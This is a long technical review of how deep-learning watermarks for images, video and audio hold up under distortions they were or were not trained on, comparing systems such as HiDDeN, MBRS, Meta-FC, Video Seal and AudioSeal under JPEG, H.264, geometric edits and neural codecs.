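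Zhu and colleagues therefore trained on two differentiable approximations of JPEG. JPEG-Mask keeps the 25 lowest-frequency coefficients of each block's brightness and the 9 lowest of each colour channel, and sets the rest to zero. JPEG-Drop zeroes coefficients at random, more often where real JPEG rounds more coarsely. *MBRS* (Jia, Fang and Zhang, 2021) also tested a third approximation, which imitates rounding only near zero. It divides each coefficient by its step size, then cubes the result if it is below one half and otherwise leaves the result unchanged.

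All three leave out the rounding of larger coefficients. With a step size of 16, real JPEG rounds both 70 and 64 to 64 when they are low-frequency coefficients, but JPEG-Mask and the cubic version leave them unchanged. An encoder trained on either could therefore hide a bit in a difference that real compression destroys. JPEG-Mask also removes every high-frequency coefficient, although real JPEG keeps the large ones.

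### One distortion in training, another in the test

Zhu and colleagues trained one system without distortions, a specialised system for each distortion, and a combined system on all of them in turn. The reader trained without distortions got 50% of the bits wrong under both crop and JPEG, the same as guessing. Under cropout, the specialised system got 3% wrong and the combined system 6%. Under real JPEG at quality 50, the system trained on JPEG-Mask got 15% wrong. Jia, Fang and Zhang report a 37% error for the combined system under JPEG, so training on all the distortions raised the error much more for compression than for cropout.

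Training on compression also reduced image quality the most. The peak signal-to-noise ratio for brightness was 44.6 decibels with no distortions in training, 35.2 with crops and 30.1 with JPEG-Mask.

An error of 15% can make the full message unrecoverable, even with an error-correcting code, which hides extra bits so that the reader can repair mistakes. The code Zhu and colleagues tried restored the whole message when up to 5% of the bits were wrong, but succeeded less than 10% of the time once errors reached 10%.

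The HiDDeN paper tested each specialised system only on the distortion it was trained on, so its results do not measure transfer between distortions. In *Distortion Agnostic Deep Watermarking*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2020) tested specialised HiDDeN systems on each other's distortions and on some that none had trained on. Accuracy was high mainly when the test distortion matched the training one. Training on one distortion did little for robustness to the others, as with image classifiers trained on noise or on small shifts.

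### Real compression in the training loop

MBRS includes real JPEG compression in joint training, even though it provides no gradient. For each batch of 16 images, MBRS randomly chooses real JPEG, simulated JPEG or no distortion. Real JPEG trains the reader on the codec's actual artifacts. Simulated JPEG provides a gradient, so the encoder can adapt to compression. Training without distortion keeps the message readable in untouched images.

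The encoder gets no message gradient in the batches with real JPEG, but the optimiser has momentum, meaning that each update partly continues the previous ones. Jia, Fang and Zhang argue that this keeps the encoder moving in a useful direction until the next batch with a gradient. They tested the three paths by removing them, mostly at similar image quality:

| Paths in training | Bits misread, real JPEG at quality 50 |
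|---|---|
| Simulated JPEG | 35.65% |
| Simulated JPEG, no distortion | 36.18% |
| Real JPEG, simulated JPEG | 0.0991% |
| Real JPEG, no distortion | 0.0084% |
| All three | 0.0040% |

Real JPEG accounts for almost all of the difference. The simulated path, which is meant to give the encoder a gradient from compression, adds little when training also includes real JPEG and undistorted batches. With 64-bit messages in 5,000 test images, the last two rows differ by about 14 wrong bits in 320,000. The undistorted batches probably provide much of the same benefit as the simulated path, because their gradient reaches the encoder through a reader that real JPEG has already trained to detect signals that survive compression.

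Alternating the paths seems to be essential. In another comparison, at about 40 decibels, 33.7% of bits were wrong at JPEG quality 50 when both networks trained without distortion and the reader then trained alone on real JPEG. The error rate fell to 15.9% when the first stage used simulated JPEG, and to 0.08% with MBRS.

Such comparisons need equal image quality because a stronger watermark is easier to read. MBRS can scale the encoder's changes to the image after training. Doubling them lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 42.0 to 36.0 decibels and cut the error at quality 50 from 1.35% to 0.0002%. HiDDeN had a 15% error even though its watermark was more visible than the one MBRS used, so the improvement is larger than the error rates alone suggest, though some of it may come from MBRS's different network.

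Under the three-valued label, these results don't count as transfer. A system trained on real JPEG at quality 50 got 0.03% of bits wrong at that quality, 4.1% at quality 30 and 26.3% at quality 10. The last two belong under "trained on, outside range". Training at quality 10 reduced them to 1.2% and 14.6%, but raised the error at quality 50 to 0.19%. HiDDeN is harder to label because it was trained on an imitation of JPEG, not the codec itself. A label for compression should record whether training used the real codec or an imitation.

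Adding a distortion to the list doesn't always help. One version of MBRS trained on crops but still got 45.9% of bits wrong when a crop kept 3.5% of the image. It stored each bit in one small region, so a crop removed most bits entirely. A second version spread every bit over the whole picture and got 4.2% wrong. Its task was easier because it hid 30 bits instead of 64, but the first version's layout was clearly a large part of the problem. The second version also reduced the error under cropout, which was not on the training list, from 32.9% to 0.003%. Cropout does resemble the training crops, though. Jia, Fang and Zhang padded those crops with white to restore the image's size, so both distortions leave a single watermarked square.

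### A network that invents the distortions

Luo and colleagues replaced the list with an attack network, a small two-layer network that learns to distort watermarked images. It minimises

$$\alpha_1\lVert I_a-I_w\rVert^2-\alpha_2\lVert M'_a-M\rVert^2$$

where I_a is the attacked image and M′_a the message the reader recovers from it. The first term keeps the distortion small, and the second rewards reading errors. After every five updates of the attack network, the encoder and reader train on its current distortions, which include blurs, colour changes and added patterns. This is adversarial training with a network in place of the usual search.

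The second addition is an error-correcting code that expands the 30 message bits to 120 before the encoder hides them. A network learns the code from random bit flips. Training this network separately from the watermark keeps the code from adapting to one kind of distortion.

The comparison systems are HiDDeN trained without distortions and HiDDeN trained on JPEG, dropout, crop and blur. The table shows the share of bits misread under six distortions that were not on any system's training list, averaged over three strengths. Error rates worse than guessing count as 50%, as they do in Luo and colleagues' average.

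| Distortion | No distortions in training | Fixed list | Attack network and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF compression | 23.7% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.5% | 13.0% | 7.1% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 8.1% | 11.3% | 14.1% |
| Hue | 45.0% | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| Saturation | 5.2% | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Narrower width | 16.3% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Average | 21.6% | 15.7% | 11.7% |

The new method beats training on a fixed list of distortions by 4 points on average, and about 60% of that gain comes from hue changes alone. On GIF compression, which reduces the number of colours, the gain is only 2 points. Changing an image's saturation amounts to mixing each pixel's three colour values, and changing its hue is roughly the same, so the small attack network can easily imitate both. Scattering random black and white pixels is much harder for it, and under this salt-and-pepper noise the new method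 does worse than a system trained on no distortions. Training with the attack network therefore seems to protect mainly against the distortions that network can easily imitate.

Some of the improvement over the first column may come from a more visible watermark rather than from transfer. The system trained without distortions has a much fainter watermark, at 40.3 decibels, than the system trained on the fixed list (32.3) or the new method (33.7). Comparing the new method with the fixed list is fairer because their watermarks are similarly visible, though the new method's is slightly fainter.

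Luo and colleagues call JPEG, dropout, crop and blur "known" distortions because they are on the fixed list. Their own system never trained on any of them, so for that system they are unseen edit types too. These results separate the contributions of its two parts:

| Training | JPEG, quality 50 | Crop | Blur | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortions | 49.8% | 47.0% | 40.4% | 18.7% |
| Code only | 48.7% | 39.5% | 49.8% | 9.7% |
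| Attack network only | 15.0% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 5.0% |
| Both | 18.3% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

This is better evidence of transfer than the six held-out distortions. The full system outperforms the fixed list on JPEG, though it does worse on blur. But JPEG remains the hardest of the four distortions, and the only one on which adding the code to the attack network worsens the result. This is probably because 120 hidden bits must share the same faint signal, and a code can't repair the message once too many bits are wrong. MBRS, trained directly on real JPEG, got about 0.01% of bits wrong with a less visible watermark. *Data Hiding with Deep Learning*, a 2021 survey, also notes that the attack network could not beat HiDDeN systems specialised in a single distortion.

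Robustness depends heavily on the attacker used in training. When Luo and colleagues replaced the attack network with a single gradient step on the pixels, the watermark reader got 2.0% of bits wrong on the distortions it was trained on, but 49.9% under either JPEG compression or blur. Training on small pixel changes therefore gave no protection against JPEG here, although it has made image classifiers more robust to it.

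### Holding one distortion out of each batch

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-FC*, keep the list but change how training uses it. The usual practice is to apply one random distortion to each batch, which can make one update undo another. Meta-FC instead processes each batch as follows:

1. Distort the watermarked images with every distortion on the list except one, and measure the reading errors.
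2. Take a trial step that reduces those errors, which gives temporary copies of the encoder and reader.
3. Test the copies on the distortion left out.
4. Update the real networks to reduce the errors from both tests while keeping the watermark hard to see.

The procedure favours changes that help with several distortions and also carry over to another. In addition, a consistency term compares the reader's last-layer features for the undistorted watermarked image, f₀, with those for each distorted version, fᵢ:

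$$\sum_{i}\big(1-\cos(f_0,f_i)\big)$$

It is smallest when the features point in the same direction under every distortion. Dai and colleagues use a penalty with a similar aim for image classifiers, but they search for the worst edits in the training family.

The distortion left out in step 3 changes from batch to batch, so over the whole of training the system learns from everything on the list. For the main test, the list consisted of two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise. The researchers then tested eight distortions that do deserve the label "never trained on": JPEG at quality 50, changes of brightness, contrast and saturation, and four ways of removing parts of the image or its watermark. They trained five existing watermark designs in the usual way and with Meta-FC, at matched image quality. These are the shares of bits misread, averaged over three image collections:

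| Design | JPEG, usual training | JPEG, Meta-FC | Other seven, usual training | Other seven, Meta-FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 20.5% |
| MBRS | 37.9% | 26.2% | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| FIN | 0.1% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| SepMark | 16.8% | 9.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| DERO | 3.7% | 1.4% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

Meta-FC helped every design, by an average of 4.4 points on JPEG and 1.8 points on the other seven distortions. JPEG was not consistently harder than the others, even for systems that had never trained on it. StegaStamp and FIN read almost every bit after compression but had far more trouble with the other distortions, while MBRS and SepMark showed the opposite pattern. Blur removes fine detail much as JPEG does, so training on blur may have prepared some designs for compression. But all five trained on the same distortions, so the large differences between them must come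 mainly from how each stores and reads its message.

The experiment measures only what Meta-FC adds to ordinary training on the same list of distortions. It includes no systems trained without distortions, so it doesn't show how much protection comes from ordinary training on the blurs and noises.

Including JPEG in the training list can still matter more than using a better training procedure. MBRS, trained in the usual way on a longer list that included JPEG at quality 50, got 14.0% of bits wrong at the harsher quality of 30. When trained with Meta-FC on a list without JPEG, it got 26.2% wrong at quality 50. The watermark's strength may have differed between the two tests, but the gap is large.

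In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues removed parts of Meta-FC. The usual training left 11.5% of bits wrong under unseen distortions. Using several distortions per batch reduced the error only to 11.0%, while also holding one out reduced it to 9.0%. Adding the consistency term, which is meant to keep features stable, left the error at 9.1%. The term did help when several distortions were applied to the same image, cutting the error from 9.6% to 7.4%. Meta-FC takes about 60% more training time than the usual procedure, and Li and colleagues think no training strategy alone can fully protect against completely unseen attacks.

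### Doing without the list

Some newer systems don't train on distortions at all. *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a shallow reader with fixed random weights, designed to be insensitive to distortions. The system needs no encoder network because it adjusts each image directly until the reader reliably outputs the message.

*NAWE* (Chaban, Kinakh and colleagues, 2026) adds a repeating pattern to the image, which makes it possible to work out how the image has been moved, rotated or resized. An existing denoising network, not trained on watermarks, estimates the original picture, and subtracting that estimate exposes the pattern. The group compared this system with four trained ones on 156 settings of 34 kinds of distortion, at equal signal-to-noise ratios but with messages of different lengths. It had the lowest average error under geometric and colour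 changes. Trained systems could do better under standard JPEG and WebP, and most clearly under blur and noise. An explicit pattern can thus correct much of the shift in position without training, but it helps less when an edit removes the faint signal itself.

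## A watermark reader trained on real JPEG and video compression

Real compression gives an encoder no gradient to learn from, but a watermark reader can train on it directly because the reader only processes the result. In *A Novel Two-stage Separable Deep Learning Framework for Practical Blind Watermarking* (2019), Liu, Guo and colleagues trained the encoder and reader together on undistorted images, then froze the encoder and trained the reader alone on distorted ones. The second stage can use any distortion, even a video codec. But when Bistroń and Piotrowski trained readers this way on real compression, the readers got worse at reading compressed images, even at settings used in training.

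### Four readers, one frozen encoder

Bistroń and Piotrowski's encoder divides an image of 256 by 256 pixels into square blocks and hides one bit in each by adjusting its brightness. With a 64-bit message, the blocks are 32 pixels wide. The encoder and a base reader trained together on undistorted images, after which the researchers froze the encoder and fine-tuned three copies of the reader:

- One trained on a mix of colour and contrast changes, slight blur and solarising, which inverts the brighter pixels.
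- One trained on the same mix plus real H.264 compression.
- One trained on the same mix plus real JPEG at qualities from 75 to 95.

H.264 has a setting called the rate factor, and higher values mean stronger compression. Training used values from 16 to 23. The table shows the share of bits each of the four readers got wrong on the same 1,000 watermarked images.

| Edit in the test | Base reader | Colour and blur mix | Mix and H.264 | Mix and JPEG |
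|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| H.264, factor 16 | 10.9% | 13.2% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| H.264, factor 23 | 29.9% | 31.0% | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| H.264, factor 30 | 44.5% | 44.6% | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 28.8% | 32.9% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 39.2% | 42.9% | 46.3% | 47.2% |
| Slight blur | 1.6% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Doubled contrast | 7.8% | 8.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
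| Salt-and-pepper noise | 40.5% | 7.5% | 48.0% | 44.7% |

Training on H.264 raised the error at factor 16 from 10.9% to 20.3%, and training on JPEG raised the error at quality 75 from 28.8% to 39.5%. The colour and blur mix alone raised these errors to 13.2% and 32.9%, so training on compression caused most of the increase. Oddly, each compression-trained reader did worse on its own codec than the reader trained on the other codec did.

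The differences are too large to come from the choice of test images. The 95% interval for the increase is 8.9 to 10.0 points at factor 16 and 10.3 to 11.2 points for JPEG at quality 75. But these intervals don't cover variation between training runs, and the three fine-tuned readers all used the same random seed.

Training on the colour and blur mix did transfer to salt-and-pepper noise, which none of the readers had trained on, and cut the error from 40.5% to 7.5%. Adding either codec to the training made the reader worse on this noise than the base reader, but it kept its gain on slight blur, which was part of the mix.

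Training also failed to help with contrast changes. All three fine-tuned readers had trained on changes up to a doubling of contrast, but none of them read such images better than the base reader.

### Missing information and noisy gradients

Bistroń and Piotrowski attribute the failure to the frozen encoder. A watermark is least visible in faint, fine detail, which is also what codecs discard. Training an encoder without a codec does not push it to put the message anywhere else, and no reader can recover what the codec has removed. They suggest that training did harm because compressed images still produce gradients even if the reader can't learn to read them, and those gradients would be noise that pulls the reader towards worse solutions. They label this explanation of the harm as interpretation.

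The measured error rates support only part of this account. Missing information limits how well any reader can do, but it can't explain why training made one reader worse. At factor 16, the base reader got 89.1% of the bits right. The H.264-trained reader started as a copy of the base reader and got 79.7% right after training, on the same compressed images, so those images still held enough information for a better reading.

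Noisy gradients could have caused this damage, but Bistroń and Piotrowski did not measure the gradients. They expect noisy gradients to make a reader worse at edits it can't learn to handle and better at those it can. That fits the results for compression and blur, but not those for salt-and-pepper noise, which the colour and blur reader's results had shown to be learnable.

Overly large updates at the start of training may also have damaged the reader. During the H.264 run, the error on blurred validation images fell about a thousandfold over 62 passes through the data, while the error on compressed images stayed flat. If the error on compressed images was flat throughout but the final reader was much worse than the base reader, most of the damage probably occurred before the first measurement. If large initial updates caused it, gentler fine-tuning might avoid it.

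Blur also removes fine detail, but the readers learned to handle it. The colour and blur reader was trained on blur only 3 pixels wide, yet under a blur 7 pixels wide it misread just 7.5% of bits, compared with 48.9% for the base reader. Training probably helped because blur weakens fine detail without always erasing it, so a reader can learn to amplify what remains, whereas a codec rounds many small values to exactly zero. The result also shows that a base reader can be close to chance while most of the message is still in the image.

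Making the watermark itself 1.5 times as strong did help against compression. With no new training, it cut the base reader's error from 28.8% to 24.6% under JPEG at quality 75 and from 29.9% to 26.2% under H.264 at factor 23, but it lowered image quality by 3.5 decibels. A stronger watermark is not an option for long messages. With 16,384 bits, each block is only 2 pixels wide, and of the six strengths tested, only the original one kept the error on undistorted images below 0.1%.

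### When the reader looks in the wrong place

Cropping and rotation cause a different problem, because the signal may survive while the reader reads each bit from the wrong place. This is why cropping to half the area gave an error rate of 49.3%, while an equally large change in brightness barely affected the reading. Across 31 edits, Bistroń and Piotrowski found almost no relation between the size of the change and the error rate (a rank correlation of −0.06).

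Blanking out a fifth of the image does much less harm than its size suggests, because everything else stays in place. Guessing gets half of the blanked bits right, so the expected error is 10%, and the measured errors were between 9.0% and 10.2% for four message lengths. By the same arithmetic, a reader that could perfectly align the half of the image left after a crop would still misread about 25% of the bits, so lost alignment accounts for roughly the other 24 points of the crop's error.

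A reader tolerates more movement when the blocks are larger. Rotating the image by 5 degrees moves the centre of a corner block about 14 pixels, less than half the width of a 32-pixel block, and the base reader misread 2.1% of bits. Rotating it by 10 degrees moves the centre about 28 pixels, and the error rose to 22.1%. The error at 10 degrees was 44.0% with 16-pixel blocks and 50.0% with 2-pixel blocks.

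Smaller blocks also mean longer messages, so Bistroń and Piotrowski tested a version with four bits in each 8-pixel block. Its error at 10 degrees was 49.8%, compared with 49.1% for one bit per block. They conclude that block size matters and message length does not, but both error rates were so close to the 50% expected from guessing that the test could hardly have revealed an effect of message length.

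One of their examples of lost alignment, shrinking an image to 70%, is doubtful. They say this edit moves the grid, and the base reader misread 47.5% of bits after it. But the result was much closer to the original than an image rotated by 10 degrees (29.4 decibels, against 13.8). They had probably enlarged the image back to its original size, so it lost detail instead of alignment. They also say that shrinking to 90% leaves the grid in place.

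The obvious remedy is to train the reader on geometrically distorted images. Bistroń and Piotrowski fine-tuned another reader with rotations of up to 10 degrees, shrinking to as little as 80% of the original size, and changes of perspective. The figures are again shares of bits misread.

| Edit in the test | Base reader | Colour and blur mix | Trained on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 5 degrees | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
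| Rotation, 10 degrees | 22.1% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Rotation, 30 degrees | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.2% |
| Crop to 80% of the area | 18.3% | 19.9% | 17.2% |
| Shrinking to 90% | 23.4% | 36.9% | 20.5% |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 48.9% | 7.5% | 23.7% |

Even within its training range, this reader gained only 0.3 points on rotations. It also lost part of the protection against blur that the colour and blur mix gives.

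### Shifted bits and shifted words

Blanking part of an image is like overwriting a few words of a text, while cropping is more like deleting the opening words, which shifts all the others. In both images and text, training on edits that change values in place does little to prepare a model for edits that move content. The reader trained on colour changes and blur gained nothing on rotations, and RE2, trained on word substitutions, gained almost nothing against insertions.

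Text classifiers have an advantage over a grid watermark because they produce only one answer, and evidence for it may be spread through the whole file. This is why *RS-Del* can delete most of a file at random. A watermark reader must recover 64 separate answers, each stored in one block, so it has to identify each block, which a vote over random fragments would not do.

Images have a different advantage. Insertions can occur at any number of places in a text, but rotating, cropping or tilting a picture moves all of it by one rule, which eight numbers describe. A program that estimates those numbers can undo the movement before reading. Fernandez, Souček and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking*, do this with SyncSeal, a second watermark that carries no message:

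1. An encoder adds the alignment watermark on top of the ordinary one.
2. After the image has been edited, a second network estimates where its four corners lay in the original picture.
3. Those four points determine the movement, and the program reverses it.
4. The ordinary reader then looks for the message.

SyncSeal's two networks trained together on crops, horizontal flips, perspective changes and rotations of up to 135 degrees, along with JPEG, blur and colour changes. On 512 by 512 pixel test images, the estimated corners were off by 4.1 pixels on average, and by 5.2 when JPEG at quality 40 followed the geometric edit. Halving the contrast after a perspective change raised the error to 90 pixels.

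At this image size, a 64-bit grid would have blocks 64 pixels wide, so an error of 4 pixels would matter little. A 16,384-bit grid would have blocks only 4 pixels wide, and the same error could shift the watermark reader onto the neighbouring block.

SyncSeal does not help every watermark. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026) reports that it made MaskWM messages much easier to recover after rotation, shearing and shifts, but barely helped after vertical flips, which were not in its training. With *Pixel Seal* (2025), a watermark for images and video, SyncSeal made recovery worse even on unedited images.

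### Other readers behind frozen encoders

Bistroń and Piotrowski present the compression result as a limit on every scheme that trains a reader for a frozen encoder, although they acknowledge that they measured only one kind of reader and that their claim about other kinds is a prediction. Unlike many others, their system also arranges the message in a grid and uses an encoder that was never trained on any distortion.

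Readers trained behind such an encoder have also done poorly on JPEG with other networks. Jia and colleagues' reader misread about a third of the bits at quality 50. They argued that training in separate stages finds the best solution for each stage but not for the whole system. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested the same approach with 30-bit messages in *END²*. Their reader misread 25.4% of bits at quality 50, even after training on real JPEG at that quality.

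Sun and colleagues' own method reduced this to 0.05% at the same image quality by continuing to train the encoder. It uses two readers, one that reads the undistorted watermarked image and passes a gradient back to the encoder, and one that reads the compressed version. Training makes the two readers' internal features more similar, and the readers swap roles after every batch. The encoder therefore learns from a reader trained on compressed images, without receiving a gradient through the codec.

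Neither Jia and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report how a reader without JPEG training would have done with the same encoder, so their results show that reader-only training leaves many errors, but not whether it adds any. The 2021 survey *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* credits Liu and colleagues' use of real distortions with improving robustness to JPEG and GIF compression. Poor performance on JPEG after reader-only training therefore seems fairly common, but only Bistroń and Piotrowski provide evidence that such training does harm.

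The result for rotation looks more specific to Sun and colleagues' design. They kept the encoder frozen and trained a reader on a mix of distortions that included rotation. The reader misread only 0.15% of bits after a 10-degree rotation, but 44.8% after JPEG compression at quality 50. They borrowed the network design from *MBRS*, whose 30-bit version spreads each bit over the whole picture. If they used that version, the layout may explain why rotation caused so few errors.

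### Video Seal's second phase

Training the reader alone has worked under H.264 when the encoder had already trained on distortions. Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024), in *Video Seal*, describe a system that hides 96 bits in video. Its encoder combines the message into one list of numbers and repeats that list at every position in its internal features, so no bit belongs to a particular block. The training has two phases:

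1. The encoder and reader train together, first on images and then on a mix of images and video. The distortions include colour changes, blur, JPEG, H.264, crops, changes of perspective and rotations of up to 10 degrees.
2. The researchers freeze the encoder and continue to train the reader on distorted images and video. The watermark itself no longer changes, so the reader can improve at no cost in image quality.

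Real H.264 can take part in the joint phase through a trick called a straight-through estimator. The reader receives

$$x_{\text{aug}} = x_w + \text{nograd}\big(T(x_w)-x_w\big)$$

where x_w is the watermarked frame, T(x_w) is the compressed version, and "nograd" marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The sum equals the compressed frame, so the reader sees real compression. The gradient, however, returns to the encoder as if the codec had changed nothing.

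To test the second phase, Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues trained several models with 64-bit and 128-bit messages jointly for 1,000 rounds, then trained only the readers for another 200. Accuracy rose under H.264 at factor 30, which is stronger than the factors of 9 to 27 used in training. It also rose when a crop and a brightness change accompanied the compression. The paper shows these gains only on a graph. It doesn't compare them with 200 more rounds of joint training, so extra training time may account for some of the improvement.

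Some of these models were trained without compression in the joint phase, and it was added only after the encoder was frozen. The second phase improved them about as much as the others, though including compression from the start seemed slightly better overall. The models that started without it are the closest to Bistroń and Piotrowski's experiment, where the encoder was also trained without a codec before the reader began training on one.

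The gains show that a reader can learn to cope with a codec even when the encoder is frozen. Training on other distortions may have led Video Seal's encoder to put the message in coarser features, which also survive compression. Li and colleagues' Meta-FC experiments fit this explanation, since two of their five watermark designs read almost every bit after JPEG when trained only on blur and noise. But Video Seal differs from Bistroń and Piotrowski's system in its networks and message layout as well as its training. A direct test would be to retrain Bistroń and Piotrowski's encoder on distortions other than compression, freeze it, and then repeat their reader training.

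Video Seal also shows that joint training can make a watermark withstand movement of the pixels. The table compares Video Seal with MBRS, whose training included JPEG but not H.264 and used crops that left the surviving pixels in place. The first three rows are for photographs and the last two are for video.

| Edit in the test | Bits misread, Video Seal | Bits misread, MBRS |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10 degrees | 4% | 50% |
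| Rotation, 30 degrees | 42% | 50% |
| Crop to half the area | 8% | 50% |
| H.264, factor 30 | 3% | 2% |
| H.264, factor 40 | 11% | 20% |

Video Seal handles the rotations it was trained on, but its accuracy is close to chance at 30 degrees, so its robustness to rotation doesn't extend far beyond the training range. Both the training distortions and the network design matter. A HiDDeN system that Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues trained on the same distortions misread 17% of bits at 10 degrees.

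MBRS's low error at factor 30 suggests that training on JPEG transfers to H.264, a closely related codec, but nobody tested the same network without JPEG training. MBRS's figures are also not comparable with Bistroń and Piotrowski's, because the readers here combined their results over three seconds of video, usually at a higher resolution.

Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that protection against compression has to come from the encoder, and some newer systems train the encoder. *COVER* (2026), a video watermark, trains its encoder and reader together, using a differentiable approximation of the codec. It also includes a frozen general-purpose video network, which is not the watermark encoder. *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* mainly fine-tunes the encoder to resist adversarial attacks, because adversarial training of the reader makes it less accurate on undistorted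 images.

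## Watermarks in images and sound after compression by neural networks

Training a watermark encoder on conventional compression pushes the watermark into the parts of a signal that JPEG or H.264 keeps. A neural codec may keep different parts, because it learns what to keep during its own training. Many watermarks that withstand MP3 or JPEG fail completely after neural compression, and training on one neural codec helps with some others but not all.

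### How a neural codec rebuilds a signal

Chen, Lai and colleagues, in *LATENT-MARK*, write the whole process as

$$\hat s = D(Q(E(s)))$$

1. An encoder network E turns the signal s into a much shorter list of numbers, the code.
2. Q rounds the code. Image codecs usually round each number to an integer. Audio codecs usually replace each group of numbers with the nearest entry in a learned table.
3. A decoder network D builds a new signal from the rounded code. Training pushes it to look or sound like the original.

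Many audio codecs use several tables in turn. The entry chosen from the first table roughly matches the sound, and each later entry corrects what the earlier ones missed. One version of the Descript Audio Codec (DAC) divides each second of sound into 75 frames and uses 32 tables of 1,024 entries each. Picking one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so the total is 24,000 bits per second, or 24 kbps. The same recording takes 384 kbps uncompressed, at 16 bits per sample. Using fewer tables lowers the bit rate.

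For example, suppose the first table contains 0 and 1, and the second contains −0.25 and 0.25. A value of 0.70 becomes 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. If a faint watermark raises the value to 0.73, the result is still 0.75, so compression removes the watermark's change.

JPEG loses small differences in the same way, but its decoder only reverses the arithmetic, so whatever remains of a hidden signal comes back weakened. A neural decoder has also learned what speech or photographs are usually like. O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues point out in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) that low-bit-rate codecs replace fine detail with a plausible substitute. The decoded recording can therefore sound right but contain none of the watermark.

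Rounding causes only part of the loss. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) added a small random change to the code produced by EnCodec, a widely used audio codec, then decoded the result to sound and encoded it again. With rounding switched off, an average of 31% of the change survived in its original direction, so the decoder and encoder alone removed most of it. With rounding, the average fell to 24% at 24 kbps and 16% at 6 kbps.

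### Image watermarks under learned compression

In *ONRW*, Ding, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested seven image watermarks, including their own, under five neural codecs from 2018 and 2020. Their method finds the noise from which the image generator Stable Diffusion would produce a given picture, adjusts that noise until a watermark decoder recovers a 48-bit message, and generates the picture again. The adjustment accounts for crops, rotations, resizing, brightness changes and JPEG, but not neural compression.

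The table shows the share of bits misread for four of the seven watermarking methods. Stable Signature builds its watermark into an image generator, and SSL Watermark adjusts each image to suit a pretrained network. For the neural codec, the paper gives ONRW's accuracy and its lead over the other three methods, so their figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| Watermark | No edit | JPEG, quality 80 | JPEG, quality 50 | Neural codec, setting 4 |
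|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 1% | 7% | 17% | 73% |
| SSL Watermark | 1% | 27% | 41% | 50% |
| Stable Signature | 1% | 10% | 16% | 53% |
| ONRW | 1% | 3% | 11% | 39% |

Only ONRW does better than guessing under the neural codec, but not by enough to be useful for a single image. It gets about 29 of 48 bits right, and an image with no watermark would match at least that many about one time in ten. HiDDeN's 73% bit error rate is odd, since a decoder with no information should get half the bits wrong. Either the codec consistently biases the decoder toward wrong bits or the reported gap is mistaken.

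HiDDeN and Stable Signature fail under the neural codec, even though more than 80% of their bits can still be read correctly after JPEG compression at quality 50. The two quality scales are not comparable, however. The neural codec results for Dwt-Dct and RivaGAN, two of the older watermarks, show little about whether robustness carries over, because JPEG at quality 50 already reduced their bit accuracy to chance.

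Ding and colleagues compare their own method with its rivals, but they report matching measurements of image quality only for other watermarks based on image generators. Some of ONRW's lead over HiDDeN and SSL Watermark could therefore come from a stronger watermark. They also don't report neural-codec results for a version made without JPEG, so we can't tell from this experiment whether preparing for JPEG helped.

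### Audio watermarks side by side

Tests on sound cover more codecs and give bit rates. O'Reilly and colleagues put five watermarks into 200 five-second speech clips and measured how many marks each detector found when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked clips, a rate at which guessing would find 1% of the marks. AudioSeal and WavMark add a faint learned signal to the waveform. Timbre and MaskMark alter the spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. Collaborative is part of a network that generates speech, and its mark shows only that the speech is synthetic.

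| Edit | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation | 96% | 98% | 100% | 93% | 83% |
| Slight speed change | 15% | 0% | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| MP3, 24 kbps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Opus, 24 kbps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 100% | 0% | 68% | 15% | 26% |
| DAC, 8 kbps | 100% | 0% | 92% | 22% | 69% |
| FACodec, 4.8 kbps | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 44% |
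| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbps | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% | 37% |
| TiCodec, 3 kbps | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 41% |
| EnCodec variant, 2.2 kbps | 1% | 0% | 6% | 7% | 2% |

EnCodec did much more damage than MP3 or Opus to every watermark except AudioSeal, whose training included EnCodec. All three codecs ran at 24 kbps here, so bit rate alone can't explain the difference. Between 3 and 5 kbps, only Collaborative's detector finds many marks, and its training included DAC. This test included no version trained without DAC. At 2.2 kbps, no detector finds more than 7% of marks.

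A slight change of speed makes AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre watermarks much harder to detect than MP3 compression does, because it moves everything the detector looks for, as cropping or rotating an image does.

In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure, which was how often the whole message was recovered without error. They tested four systems on speech, music and environmental sound against 20 edits, including compression by the neural codecs EnCodec and DAC. They also retrained two of the systems on all 20 edits. The results given here are for the stronger settings, at which listeners could hear the edits but still found them acceptable.

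| Watermark | Reverberation | Time stretch | MP3 | EnCodec | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 57% | 90% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| WavMark | 73% | 60% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| AudioSeal | 22% | 72% | 92% | 65% | 0% |
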